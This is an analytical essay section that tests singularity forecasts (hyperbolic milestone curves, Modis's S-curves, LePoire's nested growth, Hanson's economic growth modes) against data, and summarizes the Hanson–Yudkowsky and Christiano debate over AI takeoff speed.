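In *Towards a Theory of Meta-System Transitions* (1995), Heylighen and Joslyn write that the theory can help people anticipate the next level of organization. The obvious method is to apply the formula once more. If control of thought is culture, the next activity should be control of culture.

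Potapov mentions two forms this possibility could take. It may already be happening, as people interact through the internet with each other and with artificial agents. Or it may come as a Global Brain, in which people and computers around the world work together as a single thinking system. organism.earth's *metasystem transition*, a collection of works on the subject, describes a discussion between Heylighen and the evolutionary biologist Wilson about people becoming the neurons of a planetary brain. It also describes a 2015 article by Cadell Last, who attributes earlier transitions in human organization to new media and new sources of energy, and thinks the internet and renewable energy could bring about a fourth.

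At the end of his book, Turchin expects that people will eventually exchange information directly between their nervous systems, with some higher system controlling the joined network. He says only that this is "perhaps not too far in the future". He also worries that humans may be unsuitable material for further integration, as ants were, and that evolution on Earth may have reached a dead end.

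Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell give a reason for doubt in a second 1995 paper. Cells in a body share the same genes, so they have little to gain by competing, but people who cooperate remain rivals. They conclude that human society is therefore only weakly integrated, and that the path to integration at the world level will be "long and difficult". Biologists have not even settled whether the previous step is complete. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) introduces a collection of papers, co-edited by Szathmáry, on whether human society already is, or may become, a new level that dominates the individuals within it.

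The theory is no more specific about hardware, by which Potapov means whatever physically carries out the control. He observes that it does not explain how nervous systems came to supplement DNA, so an observer before the first animals could not have used it to predict neurons. It also leaves open whether the next level will consist of human brains connected directly to each other, computers that steer culture through recommendations, or a system that no longer includes people. Potapov concludes only that the next level will most likely build on human culture.

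## Why growth may bend before the date

No real process can follow a hyperbola all the way to the date when it becomes infinite. Milestones take time, energy and people, and the world has a finite supply of each. Even Panov, whose calculation put the date at 2004, accepts that limited resources keep the rate of evolution from becoming infinite. After leaving the hyperbola, growth could become exponential or follow an S-curve.

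### What early data cannot show

An S-curve looks exponential at first, and Modis calculated how long the resemblance lasts. When an S-curve has covered a share p of the way to its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − p). At 1 percent of the ceiling, the gap is about 1 percent, which no historical data could reveal. At 13 percent, the gap is 15 percent, and Modis thinks most people would then agree that the curves differ. Even over the years from 1859 to 1951, an exponential fits cumulative American oil production about as well as an S-curve does.

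The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. In the same 2012 chapter, Modis fits two S-curves to world population. The curve for the twentieth century levels off below 10 billion, while the curve for the last two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent. The chapter also describes the second curve as 23 percent complete, which would put its ceiling near 26 billion, so one of these figures must be wrong. Either way, the ceiling depends heavily on where the data begin.

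Modis also expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before it levelled off. Intel's largest processor of 2012 had about 3 billion, and Nvidia's Blackwell had 208 billion in 2024. Blackwell is a different type of processor and consists of two joined chips, but each chip has more than thirty times as many transistors as Intel's processor.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to take over whenever an old one levels off. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. This must eventually happen in a finite world, but nobody can tell from the small curves completed so far how high the larger one will go.

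Fitting a hyperbola to short records is no easier. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking 2026 blog post, Cam Pedersen tried it with five measures of AI progress. For four of them, the fit kept improving as the singularity date moved later, because a hyperbola is almost straight far from its singularity, so the best date was the latest one the search allowed. Only the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI had a finite best date, in 2034, and that number measures researchers' interest rather than what AI can do.

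But the other four results are weak evidence against acceleration. One measure was a test score that cannot exceed 100 percent, and another had only two data points. A third was the amount of AI output a dollar buys, but Pedersen took its logarithm first, so a straight line means exponential growth.

### The population curve that reached its date

The best test of a hyperbola comes from world population, because its singularity date has now passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in *Science* entitled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population from AD 1 to 1958, and that was the day on which it became infinite. Korotayev uses a rounded version of their formula:

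population in millions = 215,000/(2027 − t)

Between 1000 and 1970, this formula accounts for 99.6 percent of the variation in population. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates from 2024. On a hyperbola of this form, the yearly growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the date.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate on the formula | Actual growth rate |
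|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 30.7 | 7.9 | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 107.5 | 8.2 | 50% | 0.9% |

The same UN projections put the population at about 8.3 billion in 2026 and expect a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Biology alone would have stopped the population from following the curve all the way to the date. In the last eighteen months, the population would have had to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. One day before the date, the formula gives 78 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of dry land.

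The curve bent decades before it reached any such limit. LePoire writes in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* that the growth rate peaked at about 2.2 percent a year in the 1960s. Earlier in the century, medicine had sharply cut child deaths, and population growth had sped up. But as incomes rose and schooling and contraception spread, couples chose to have fewer children. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Modis attributes it mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than raise large families. Technology kept advancing but no longer sped up population growth.

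The bend was hard to see at the time. During the 1970s, world population growth fell below the rate needed to follow the hyperbola, and Korotayev dates the turning point to 1973. In 1980 the population was only about 3 percent below the curve. The number of people added each year kept rising until around 1990, and the total is still rising. "Slowing down" can therefore mean a fall below the hyperbola, a lower percentage growth rate or a smaller yearly increase, and these can begin decades apart.

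### Does the date mark a turning point?

Korotayev argues that von Foerster's team had found something real. He reads a singularity date as a sign that a long acceleration is about to give way to a slowdown. He believes that the slowdown in the milestones also began a few decades before their fitted dates of 2027 and 2029. As further evidence, he cites world economic output, whose growth also stopped accelerating hyperbolically in the early 1970s. IQ.HSE's *Andrey Korotayev in Tanzania* reports a more detailed version, in which the singularity occurred in 2018 and a new acceleration will begin in 2030 and reach its own turning point around 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

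This reading is more sensible than expecting infinite growth, but the date contributes little to it. A hyperbola's singularity date is only the latest time by which growth must have left the curve, and population left it half a century earlier. We also can't infer from the date what happens next, because growth could leave the hyperbola by becoming exponential, without slowing down in percentage terms. Korotayev's forecast of a slowdown therefore depends on his other evidence, much of which concerns population.

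Population is a reasonable guide to technology if the number of inventors limits the number of inventions. But the reason population growth slowed does not obviously apply to technology. As people become richer, they tend to want fewer children, but they do not usually want fewer medicines or less computing power. The number of transistors per processor kept doubling about every two years for half a century after population growth began to slow. The number of researchers can also grow much faster than the population, as it did when more countries built universities. Machines that do research would further weaken the link between population and technology.

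Technology may have limits of its own. LePoire, whom Korotayev quotes, lists the rising cost of energy, limited natural resources, a shortage of fundamental discoveries in physics, and the expense of repairing environmental damage. These could plausibly slow growth, but the population curve is not evidence for any of them.

Modis proposes a different link, between population growth and complexity. His fitted curve for the yearly increase in population peaks in 1997, about 25 years before his curve for complexity. He notes that this is roughly how long a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing to society. He does not claim to have proved a connection, and the match is weak evidence for one because the peaks of any two single-peaked curves will line up if one curve is shifted far enough. Much of his complexity curve around its peak is also a forecast.

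Korotayev's account implies that the rate of milestones depends on how many people are alive, in which case it should still be rising slowly. Modis suggests that it depends instead on how many people the world adds each year. If so, it should soon start to fall. The link to total population is easier to believe, because everyone alive can have ideas, including those born when the population was growing more slowly.

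### Modis's forecasts

Modis has forecast a slowdown in the milestones themselves since 2002, so some of his predictions can be checked. That year he fitted two curves to his list of milestones, an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of an S-curve. The bell curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential. The next three intervals between milestones would last 13.4, 6.3 and 3 years on the exponential, but 38, 45 and 69 years on the bell curve.

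Modis first counted the bell curve's intervals from 2000, which gave 2038, 2083 and 2152. But his latest milestone, the internet, dated from 1995, and his 2012 chapter gives 2033, 2078 and 2146 instead. By 2022 the three dates from the exponential curve had passed without a milestone he recognized, and he expected the 2033 milestone to be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

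In his 2025 paper, Modis dates the arrival of AI to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. His bell curve had predicted an interval of 38 years, which was still closer to the actual 28 than the exponential's 13.4. But 28 years is also the shortest interval on his list, and the three before it, starting with the industrial revolution, lasted 103, 46 and 46 years. By his own dates, milestones have continued to speed up, though less steadily than before, and the data do not yet show the decline he predicts.

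The new fit has 13 points, one for each milestone from the domestication of fire to the internet. Each point is one divided by the years until the next milestone, which is his measure of the complexity added. Modis fits them with the formula

f′(x) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

where x is the milestone's number, M is the total complexity the curve will ever add, α sets its steepness and x₀ is the midpoint. In the version that uses only the major events, α is 0.81, so in the early part of the curve each interval is about 2.25 times shorter than the one before. The midpoint is 13.7, between the internet at 13 and AI at 14. At its peak the curve has a height of 0.0375, which corresponds to an interval of 27 years, so on this curve milestones can never come much faster than they do now.

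After the midpoint, the curve mirrors its earlier course, so the gaps between milestones lengthen. The next milestones would fall in 2050, 2085 and 2142, or in 2052, 2092 and 2163 in a second version that includes lesser events. Modis suggests that the first milestone could combine bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

The choice of curve largely determines this result. Modis calls the decline "a direct consequence" of describing the accumulation of complexity with an S-curve. All 13 points lie before the midpoint, so they cannot show whether the other side of the curve falls, stays level or continues to rise more slowly. If the intervals stayed at 28 years, the next milestones would come in 2051, 2079 and 2107. A milestone around 2050 would therefore fit either a decline or a plateau, and the two would not clearly differ until the twenty-second century. A milestone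 around 2040 would be more informative, because it would mean the intervals were still shrinking.

The location of the peak is also uncertain. In 2002 Modis placed it around 1990, and in 2012 in the mid-1990s. A midpoint of 13.7 corresponds to about 2015. The estimated peak has moved later by almost as many years as have passed, as one would expect if the curve always bent near the newest data. Modis also tried his method on a separate list of 13 events by Richard Coren and got a midpoint around 1860. He considered this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, but the dates are 130 years apart, and the intervals were already down to about a century by then.

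The overall fit is good, but some of the errors are large. Modis's published constants give a length of about 74 years for the interval after modern physics, while his dates give 46.

Modis illustrates his physical argument for the bell shape with a cup of coffee. The arrangement is easy to describe when cream rests on top of the coffee, and again once the two have fully mixed. Complicated swirls appear only in between. Entropy, a measure of disorder, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis expects society to follow the same course.

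The comparison explains how complexity can decline in a closed system, but the Earth is not closed. It takes in sunlight and gives off heat, which has allowed life to become more complex for billions of years. The comparison also gives no date for a decline. Modis applies the same reasoning to the solar system, which has about 5 billion years of sunlight left. In his 2026 paper, Modis is more cautious, writing that whether the acceleration will continue, plateau or decline "remains an open question".

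### The overdue milestones

The hyperbola's forecasts are easier to check. On Korotayev's curve for the Modis–Kurzweil list, each interval takes up about half the time left before 2029, so counting from 1995, milestones were due in 2012, in 2020 and around the start of 2025. The same calculation for Panov's list starts in 1991, with 36 years left, and divides the remaining time by 2.65 at each step.

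| Forecast | First milestone | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, Modis | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 |
| Hyperbola, Modis–Kurzweil list | 2012 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Hyperbola, Panov's list | 2013 | 2022 | 2025 |
| S-curve, Modis | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 |

By Modis's count, only one milestone has arrived, in 2023. It came after 28 years instead of the predicted 17, an interval about 65 percent too long. None of the 26 intervals used to fit the curve was off by that much. The worst, from the first stone tools to *Homo sapiens*, was about 50 percent too long.

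Choosing recent milestones because their dates fit the hyperbola would repeat the selection problem. Smartphones for 2012, mRNA vaccines for 2020 and AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves for 2025 fit well and are important inventions, but probably not all of them matter as much as the printing press or the steam engine. There is also little time left to find more milestones. A fourth was due in November 2026 and a fifth is due in late 2027. If the date means the start of 2029, infinitely many more must follow during 2028.

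The overdue milestones are good evidence against the 2029 curve, though they do not show that technology has slowed. The new interval would fit a later singularity date, exponential growth, or an S-curve.

### Nested S-curves

Many researchers who study the milestone curve expect it to turn into an S-curve. LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* describes how this could happen. It divides history into three phases according to how living things store information. Life relied on genes from about 5 billion years ago, early humans on brains from 5 million years ago, and civilization on writing from 5,000 years ago. Each phase is a thousand times shorter than the last and contains about six smaller steps, each about a third as long as the one before.

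His equation combines hyperbolic growth with levelling off. Let y be the share of the final total that growth has reached, y′ its speed and k a constant:

- hyperbolic growth: y′ = ky²
- ordinary S-curve: y′ = ky(1 − y)
- LePoire's combination: y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

While y is small, 1 − y is close to 1, so the combined curve is almost a hyperbola. As y approaches 1, the speed of growth falls toward zero. The percentage growth rate peaks when a third of the growth is complete, and the speed peaks when half is complete.

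World population fits this pattern surprisingly well if the UN is right that it will peak at 10.3 billion. The percentage growth rate was highest in the 1960s, when the population reached 3.4 billion, a third of that peak. The yearly increase was near its largest in the late 1980s, when the population reached about 5.2 billion, half of the peak. An ordinary S-curve does not fit, because its percentage growth rate falls from the start.

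The equation also gives Korotayev's reading some mathematical support. If growth follows LePoire's equation, a hyperbola that matches its level and speed at a point before a tenth of the growth is complete becomes infinite close to the true midpoint. The date would then mark the time of fastest growth. But this is true only if the second half of the curve mirrors the first, and the early data cannot show that it will.

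LePoire uses the same symmetry to look ahead. If the midpoint came in 2000, the twenty-first century should have roughly as much change as the twentieth, and later centuries progressively less. Since three phases led up to the midpoint, three more should follow it. He finds a similar pattern in physics, where discoveries in each field follow a small S-curve and the fields together form a larger one, with its midpoint in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics was developed. The pattern suggests to him that string theory, an experimentally unconfirmed attempt to unify the forces of nature, will be half complete in 2030 and 80 percent complete in 2090.

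He offers a possible reason for the number of steps, though he acknowledges that the real reason is unknown. If the first step of a new field covers about 16 percent of the whole and later steps are about as large, roughly six will complete it. His historical dates run 5 billion, 1.5 billion, 500 million, 150 million and so on down to 150 and 50 years ago. They are evenly spaced on a logarithmic timeline almost by design, so they can illustrate the model but cannot confirm it.

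In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire asks how history would have gone if the Earth had never formed coal or oil. He thinks early steam engines could have burned wood, but industry would have run short of fuel in the later nineteenth century, and growth might have bent then. With cheap nuclear power after 1945, growth might instead have stayed on the hyperbola for longer. Nobody can test these alternatives, but they make it plausible that the timing of a bend depends on resources and decisions that don't show up in the earlier part of the curve.

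### How much growth is left after the midpoint

In *Technological Singularity*, Potapov argues that a slowdown need not be abrupt and that much growth can follow an inflection point. The S-curve supports the first point. If growth starts with a doubling time of ten years, its speed stays above three-quarters of the maximum for more than thirty years around the midpoint, so people living through those decades would hardly notice that the curve had begun to bend.

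His second point holds for the absolute amount of growth but not for the growth factor. Half of the total growth on an S-curve comes after the midpoint, but that half only doubles the level already reached. The distinction matters a great deal for Potapov's essential singularity. Suppose some measure of complexity doubles every two years and the midpoint is thirty years away. It will grow about 16,000-fold by the midpoint and then double once more, whereas if the midpoint is today, it will only double.

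Potapov's position therefore holds only if the midpoint is still well ahead. The milestones cannot show whether it is, because so few have occurred since 1995 and their dates fit several different curves.

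## Whether the intervals between transitions can shrink suddenly

A singularity this century would require the intervals between milestones to fall from decades to days within a few decades. One objection is that such a drop would break the pattern people extend to predict the singularity's date, because each past interval in the lists was typically only two or three times shorter than the one before. Modis puts 28 years between the internet and artificial intelligence, so if the next milestone came one day after AI, the interval would shrink by a factor of about 10,000.

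The objection is easy to check because it depends only on the dates on the lists, not on an S-curve or evidence of a slowdown.

### Successive ratios in the two lists

The check divides each interval by the next one, using the dates Korotayev prints for both lists. On the Modis–Kurzweil list, 125 years separate the industrial revolution from modern physics, and 50 years separate modern physics from the cluster that includes the transistor, so the interval shrank by a factor of 2.5. That list's 27 milestones give 25 such ratios. Panov's 20 give 18, using midpoints where he gives a range of dates.

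| Change from one interval to the next | Modis–Kurzweil list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 times shorter | 9 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 times shorter | 10 | 8 |
| 3 to 5 times shorter | 4 | 4 |
| More than 5 times shorter | 1 | 2 |
| Median ratio | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Largest ratio | 7.2 | 7.0 |

The largest drop in interval length on the Modis–Kurzweil list comes at the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, 1.6 million years after the first stone tools but only 230,000 years before the domestication of fire. On Panov's list it comes at the first hominids, 18 million years after the spread of the apes and 2.6 million years before stone tools. Some intervals lengthened, but only slightly. For example, flowering plants appeared 71 million years after the first mammals, and the next milestone, the extinction of the dinosaurs, came 84 million years after that.

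A 10,000-fold drop would therefore be far larger than any on either list. Seven is not a firm limit, though, because each ratio depends on three dates. If Modis had placed *Homo sapiens* 700,000 years ago instead of 555,000, the largest ratio on his list would fall from 7.2 to 4.2, which is now the second largest.

A more serious problem is that the lists could hardly show a sudden drop in the intervals even if one had occurred. Modis combined events that fell close together, and he would presumably have done the same with several upheavals in one month. The objection is therefore strong against people who trust the lists enough to calculate a date from them, but much weaker as evidence of how quickly real change can speed up.

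### Extending the series from the internet and AI

The ratios also give a forecast. If AI in 2023 followed the internet in 1995 by 28 years, and intervals halve, the next milestone comes 14 years later, in 2037. The intervals after that last 7 years, 3.5 years and so on, and they add up to another 14 years, so the series converges on 2051. With Panov's shrink factor (α) of 2.67, the next milestone comes ten and a half years after AI, in 2033 or 2034, and the limit is about 2040. (Modis's own S-curve does not give the next milestone until 2050 to 2052.)

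A different date for one milestone changes these results considerably, as the following alternatives show.

| Dates used | Next milestone, α = 2 | Limit, α = 2 | Next milestone, α = 2.67 | Limit, α = 2.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet 1995, AI 2023 | 2037 | 2051 | 2033–34 | 2040 |
| Internet 1991 | 2039 | 2055 | 2035 | 2042 |
| AI 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 2020–21 | 2029 | 2018 | 2022 |
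| AI 2026, when AI agents were doing long tasks on their own | 2041–42 | 2057 | 2038 | 2045 |
| Smartphone added in 2007 | 2031 | 2039 | 2029 | 2033 |

When α is 2, moving the date of AI by one year moves the limit by two years, because it changes both the starting point of the extrapolation and the length of the last interval. All the dates for AI in the table are defensible, but with the same shrink factor they give limits from 2029 to 2057.

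The choice of factor matters even more. On the updated Modis list, the intervals last shrank modestly, from 50 years to 45 and then to 28, or by factors of 1.1 and 1.6. If they keep shrinking by a factor of 1.6, the limit is 2069. With the average of the last two factors, about 1.34, it is 2106. The lists also leave the date of the next milestone uncertain. If the next interval shrinks by the largest ratio on the Modis–Kurzweil list, the milestone would come at about the beginning of 2027, but if it lengthens as the one earlier interval did, the milestone would be delayed until 2056.

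The forecast also shows a gap in the objection. Modest steps rule out a single leap from decades to days, but they do not stop the intervals from eventually becoming that short. With a factor of 2, milestones arrive in 2037, 2044, 2047 and 2049, and every interval after that is shorter than a year. Each step only halves the interval, but fourteen steps reduce it from 28 years to less than a day, and all fourteen together take just under 28 years. Showing that the intervals cannot become this short requires a reason why the steps must stop.

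### How long a transition has to take

The theory of metasystem transitions suggests a reason why the intervals may not be able to shrink suddenly. A new level of control has to join existing systems together, and the result then has to spread and improve. The speed of the level below limits how quickly this can happen.

Genetic enhancement is the clearest example of a limit on how short the intervals can become. More intelligent people could do better genetic research, which could produce still more intelligent people. But as Potapov notes in the collection by Logan and Braga, genetically modified humans would take years to be born and taught. If that takes 25 years, rounds of enhancement must be at least 25 years apart, however large the improvement in each round. Population growth has a similar limit. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, doubling times much shorter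 than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, although the limit might not apply once machines can substitute for human labour.

Machines have production and training times instead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that helps to build better AI, describes feedback loops in which an AI could improve chip manufacturing, chip design, the training of its successor, its own trained weights, or the software that connects it to tools. Many of these loops may take months or years. The study calls the time to complete one loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

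Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and Aₙ the capability of the system after n cycles. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date only if both of these conditions hold:

- the cycle lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite time
- Aₙ eventually exceeds every finite level

If cycles can never be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit before any future date. Each adds a finite amount of complexity, so total complexity stays finite. Even cycles that shrink toward zero may not produce a singularity, because lengths of 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on, like the earlier intervals of 100, 50 and 33.3 years, add up to an infinite time.

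The size of the improvement in each cycle hardly matters for this question. If the nth cycle takes 1/n years, no finite improvement per cycle produces a singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the cycles add up to about 101 years, and capability becomes infinite by then even if the nth cycle adds only 1/n of a unit. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simpler case, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. Doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on are all complete within four years.

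Growth can still be extremely fast when cycles have a minimum length. Suppose each cycle takes exactly one year and squares a capability that starts at 2. The capability reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and about 4.3 billion after five. Its doubling time falls from a year to about three weeks by the fifth year, but the capability is finite on every date.

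For this reason, a limit on the generation time does not limit the doubling time. Potapov predicts that the next metasystem will double in complexity in less than half a year, so he infers that its hardware will not be purely biological. A machine that needs a year for each cycle could still meet his prediction if every cycle made it more than four times as complex.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. This is hard to dispute, since signals take time to travel and experiments take time to run. A minimum interval is therefore a good argument against a true singularity, but Potapov had already given up that idea.

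A lower limit on the intervals gives only a weak argument against a sudden drop. If the shortest possible interval were three months, the next one could still be 112 times shorter than the 28 years between the internet and AI, which is far beyond any ratio between successive intervals on the lists. The limit can also change when a new level appears, as it did when culture began to evolve faster than genes. The speed of the old level limits how soon the new one can be built, but once the new level takes over its own improvement, the limit depends on its own cycle time. *Singularity and phase transition 2* describes a related case in a model of population and technology. Hyperbolic growth in that model could end when people cannot reproduce any faster or when they invent a superhuman AI, and there is no reason for the two to happen at the same time.

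### Hanson's growth modes

The main counterexample to gradual shrinkage comes from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (1998) divided the past two million years into periods of steady exponential growth, or growth modes. He used 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce. Most of these estimates come from population figures, because for most of history people lived near subsistence and extra production mainly supported more people.

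In Hanson's May 2000 revision, the doubling time falls more than a hundredfold at each change of mode. He adds the growth of animal brains as a rough guide to what came before.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

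If another mode follows and the speed-up is similar, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040, unless it runs into limits first.

The precision of "1.3 to 2.3 weeks" is misleading. The economy has never doubled every 6.3 years, and Hanson himself puts the actual doubling time at about 15 years. He explains the difference by saying that the change from farming to industry was still under way. To describe such changes, he combines the output of an old mode, x, and a new one, y, with the formula

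(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two outputs simply add together. A large a makes the economy switch almost at once to the faster mode, and an a close to zero makes the change very slow. He estimates a at 2.4 for the start of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, but only 0.094 for industry, which helped farming and received workers from it. In his fit, the change to industry is so gradual that industry does not overtake the older mode until 2020.

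Economic growth since then does not support the 6.3-year figure. World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019, according to an analysis by Open Philanthropy. If we use Hanson's observed doubling time of 15 years, industrial growth was about 60 times faster than farming growth, rather than 144 times. Another 60-fold jump would mean an economy that doubles every three months, not every two weeks.

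Hanson also fits a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, with an average error of 1.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for his preferred model. In the simpler model, the doubling time falls from 860 years to 58 and then to 15, so the speedup to industrial growth happens in two steps, by factors of about 15 and 4. The next doubling time could then be anything from about three weeks to four years. Hanson prefers the other model partly because the 58-year growth mode is hard to interpret, but the fits are too close to show clearly whether growth sped up in one huge jump or two smaller ones.

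Hanson's forecasts have changed accordingly. In June 1998, in an announcement of the work entitled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000), he wrote that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. Any of these doubling times would be dramatic, but the longest is roughly a hundred times the shortest.

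The date of the next mode is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasted for as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Comparing the industrial mode with the growth of animal brains gives 2072. Hanson tested his preferred model on data up to 1900 and got almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, but the date at which industry took over moved from 2020 to 2060. He concludes that growth rates can be estimated more reliably than timing.

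### Why fewer turning points mean larger jumps

Hanson and Modis describe much of the same history, but Hanson finds jumps of more than a hundredfold, while Modis's intervals usually shrink by a factor of about two. This is partly because Hanson divides history into fewer pieces. If intervals shrink by a factor of α, then keeping only every kth milestone makes them shrink by a factor of αᵏ. With a factor of 2.1, keeping every sixth milestone produces drops of about 86-fold, and keeping every seventh produces drops of about 180-fold.

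If we keep only four of Modis's milestones (stone tools, agriculture, the industrial revolution and AI) and leave their dates unchanged, the intervals between them are about 2.2 million years, 10,800 years and 248 years. The first drop is about 200-fold and the second about 43-fold. The objection to a sudden drop therefore depends on how many milestones a list contains, and there is no agreed number.

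Hanson's division into modes would reflect more than the resolution at which we view the record if growth had been steady within each mode. According to the analysis from Open Philanthropy, however, the economy grew faster on average as it became larger. In that case there were no separate modes, and the industrial revolution was a fast part of a continuous acceleration. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that the same graph of world output can look like a single hyperbolic trend or, on a scale of millennia, like a sudden explosion.

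Hanson found that a hyperbola fits his data much worse than his growth modes do. The hyperbola has an average error of 10 percent and puts the singularity in 2004. But his growth models have more adjustable constants than the hyperbola, and the early data are poor. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a contributor who had built his own mathematical model concedes that the data may be too bad for such mathematics to teach us more than informal argument. He also warns that if a model doesn't specify the size and pattern of its errors, any curve fits, however jagged.

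There are also very few cases. Hanson's table has three jumps, but one starts from the size of animal brains, which he admits is not obviously comparable with economic output. The other two, farming and industry, show that large jumps in growth rates can happen, but they are little help in predicting whether there will be another or how large it would be.

Even a large jump may be preceded by warning signs. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. A small part of society was therefore already growing at the later industrial pace. Foresight Institute's *Singularity part 2* suggests that computers and the internet, with doubling times of about a year, may similarly foreshadow the next economy. This is speculative, because many things grow quickly while small and then slow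 down, but it suggests that the fastest-growing sectors are a better guide to the next jump than the average of past intervals.

### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson treats his growth modes as an outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out instead of on the details of the case at hand. One of the main issues in his long debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was whether this method can predict the effects of AI. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the two argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated in person in June 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI that suddenly becomes vastly more capable by improving itself.

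Hanson expected AI to start a new growth mode, much faster than the present one, in which much of the economy would take part, as it had with farming and industry. He thought one small project was unlikely to overtake everyone else. In one of his opening posts in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, he describes how tools that help improve other tools form loops, which have always contributed to growth.

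Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would break with these precedents, and wrote in 2008 that "our present life is no good indicator of things to come." When people improve technology, their brains stay roughly the same, but a self-improving AI would also change the system that makes the improvements. He expected this feedback either to fizzle out or to run away, because a steady rise would require an unlikely balance between the two.

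He later put the point in terms of doubling times, in a partly imagined exchange with Kurzweil that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts. Suppose computing power doubles every 18 months because human engineers need that long to design better chips. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, there would be no reason to expect them to need 18 months, since they could do 18 months of thinking in 47 seconds. Factories and experiments would still take time, so the actual doubling time would be much longer. But the example shows that a past rate of growth depends on the resources that produced it and can change when they do.

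In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for familiar tasks. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before a deadline but finished one day before, as they had in the past, so their record would have given a better forecast. AI has no such record. Hanson compares it with farming and industry, Yudkowsky could compare it with the origin of life, and someone else could class it with failed prophecies of a new world. Each comparison gives a different forecast, and the outside view gives no way to choose between them. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis" and prefers to reason about causes, even if the predictions are vaguer.

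Hanson still defended his approach in 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the economy will probably enter a transition lasting about a decade, and may then double every few months or faster. Another transition could follow within a year or two. He considers AI the most likely cause. He thinks a decade would give people time to notice and correct problems with AI by ordinary testing.

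The critic replied that Hanson gives no rule for when past trends apply, and that nobody would estimate the damage from a nuclear bomb by asking how long earlier economic transitions took. In the comments, Hanson answered that the critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates and had only appealed to uncertainty. This is a fair complaint, because showing that a trend may not apply does not show how fast AI will improve. But a forecast based on two or three earlier jumps is not reliable just because nobody has a better one.

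The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since become the main defender of Hanson's side of the argument, and he relies less on ancient history. He expects a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. He argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is excellent at it, and will already speed up growth. He nevertheless gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three. His rule is the best modern form of the claim that change cannot speed up too suddenly, because it is based on how people develop technology rather than on the spacing of events on a list. It is also a modest rule, since it allows output to double in four years and then again in the next year.

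Yudkowsky answers that gradual progress in an AI's abilities may not produce gradual effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose intelligence triples every year. A rise in its IQ from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but a rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. If milestones record effects on society, they could come suddenly even if the underlying growth rate stayed constant.

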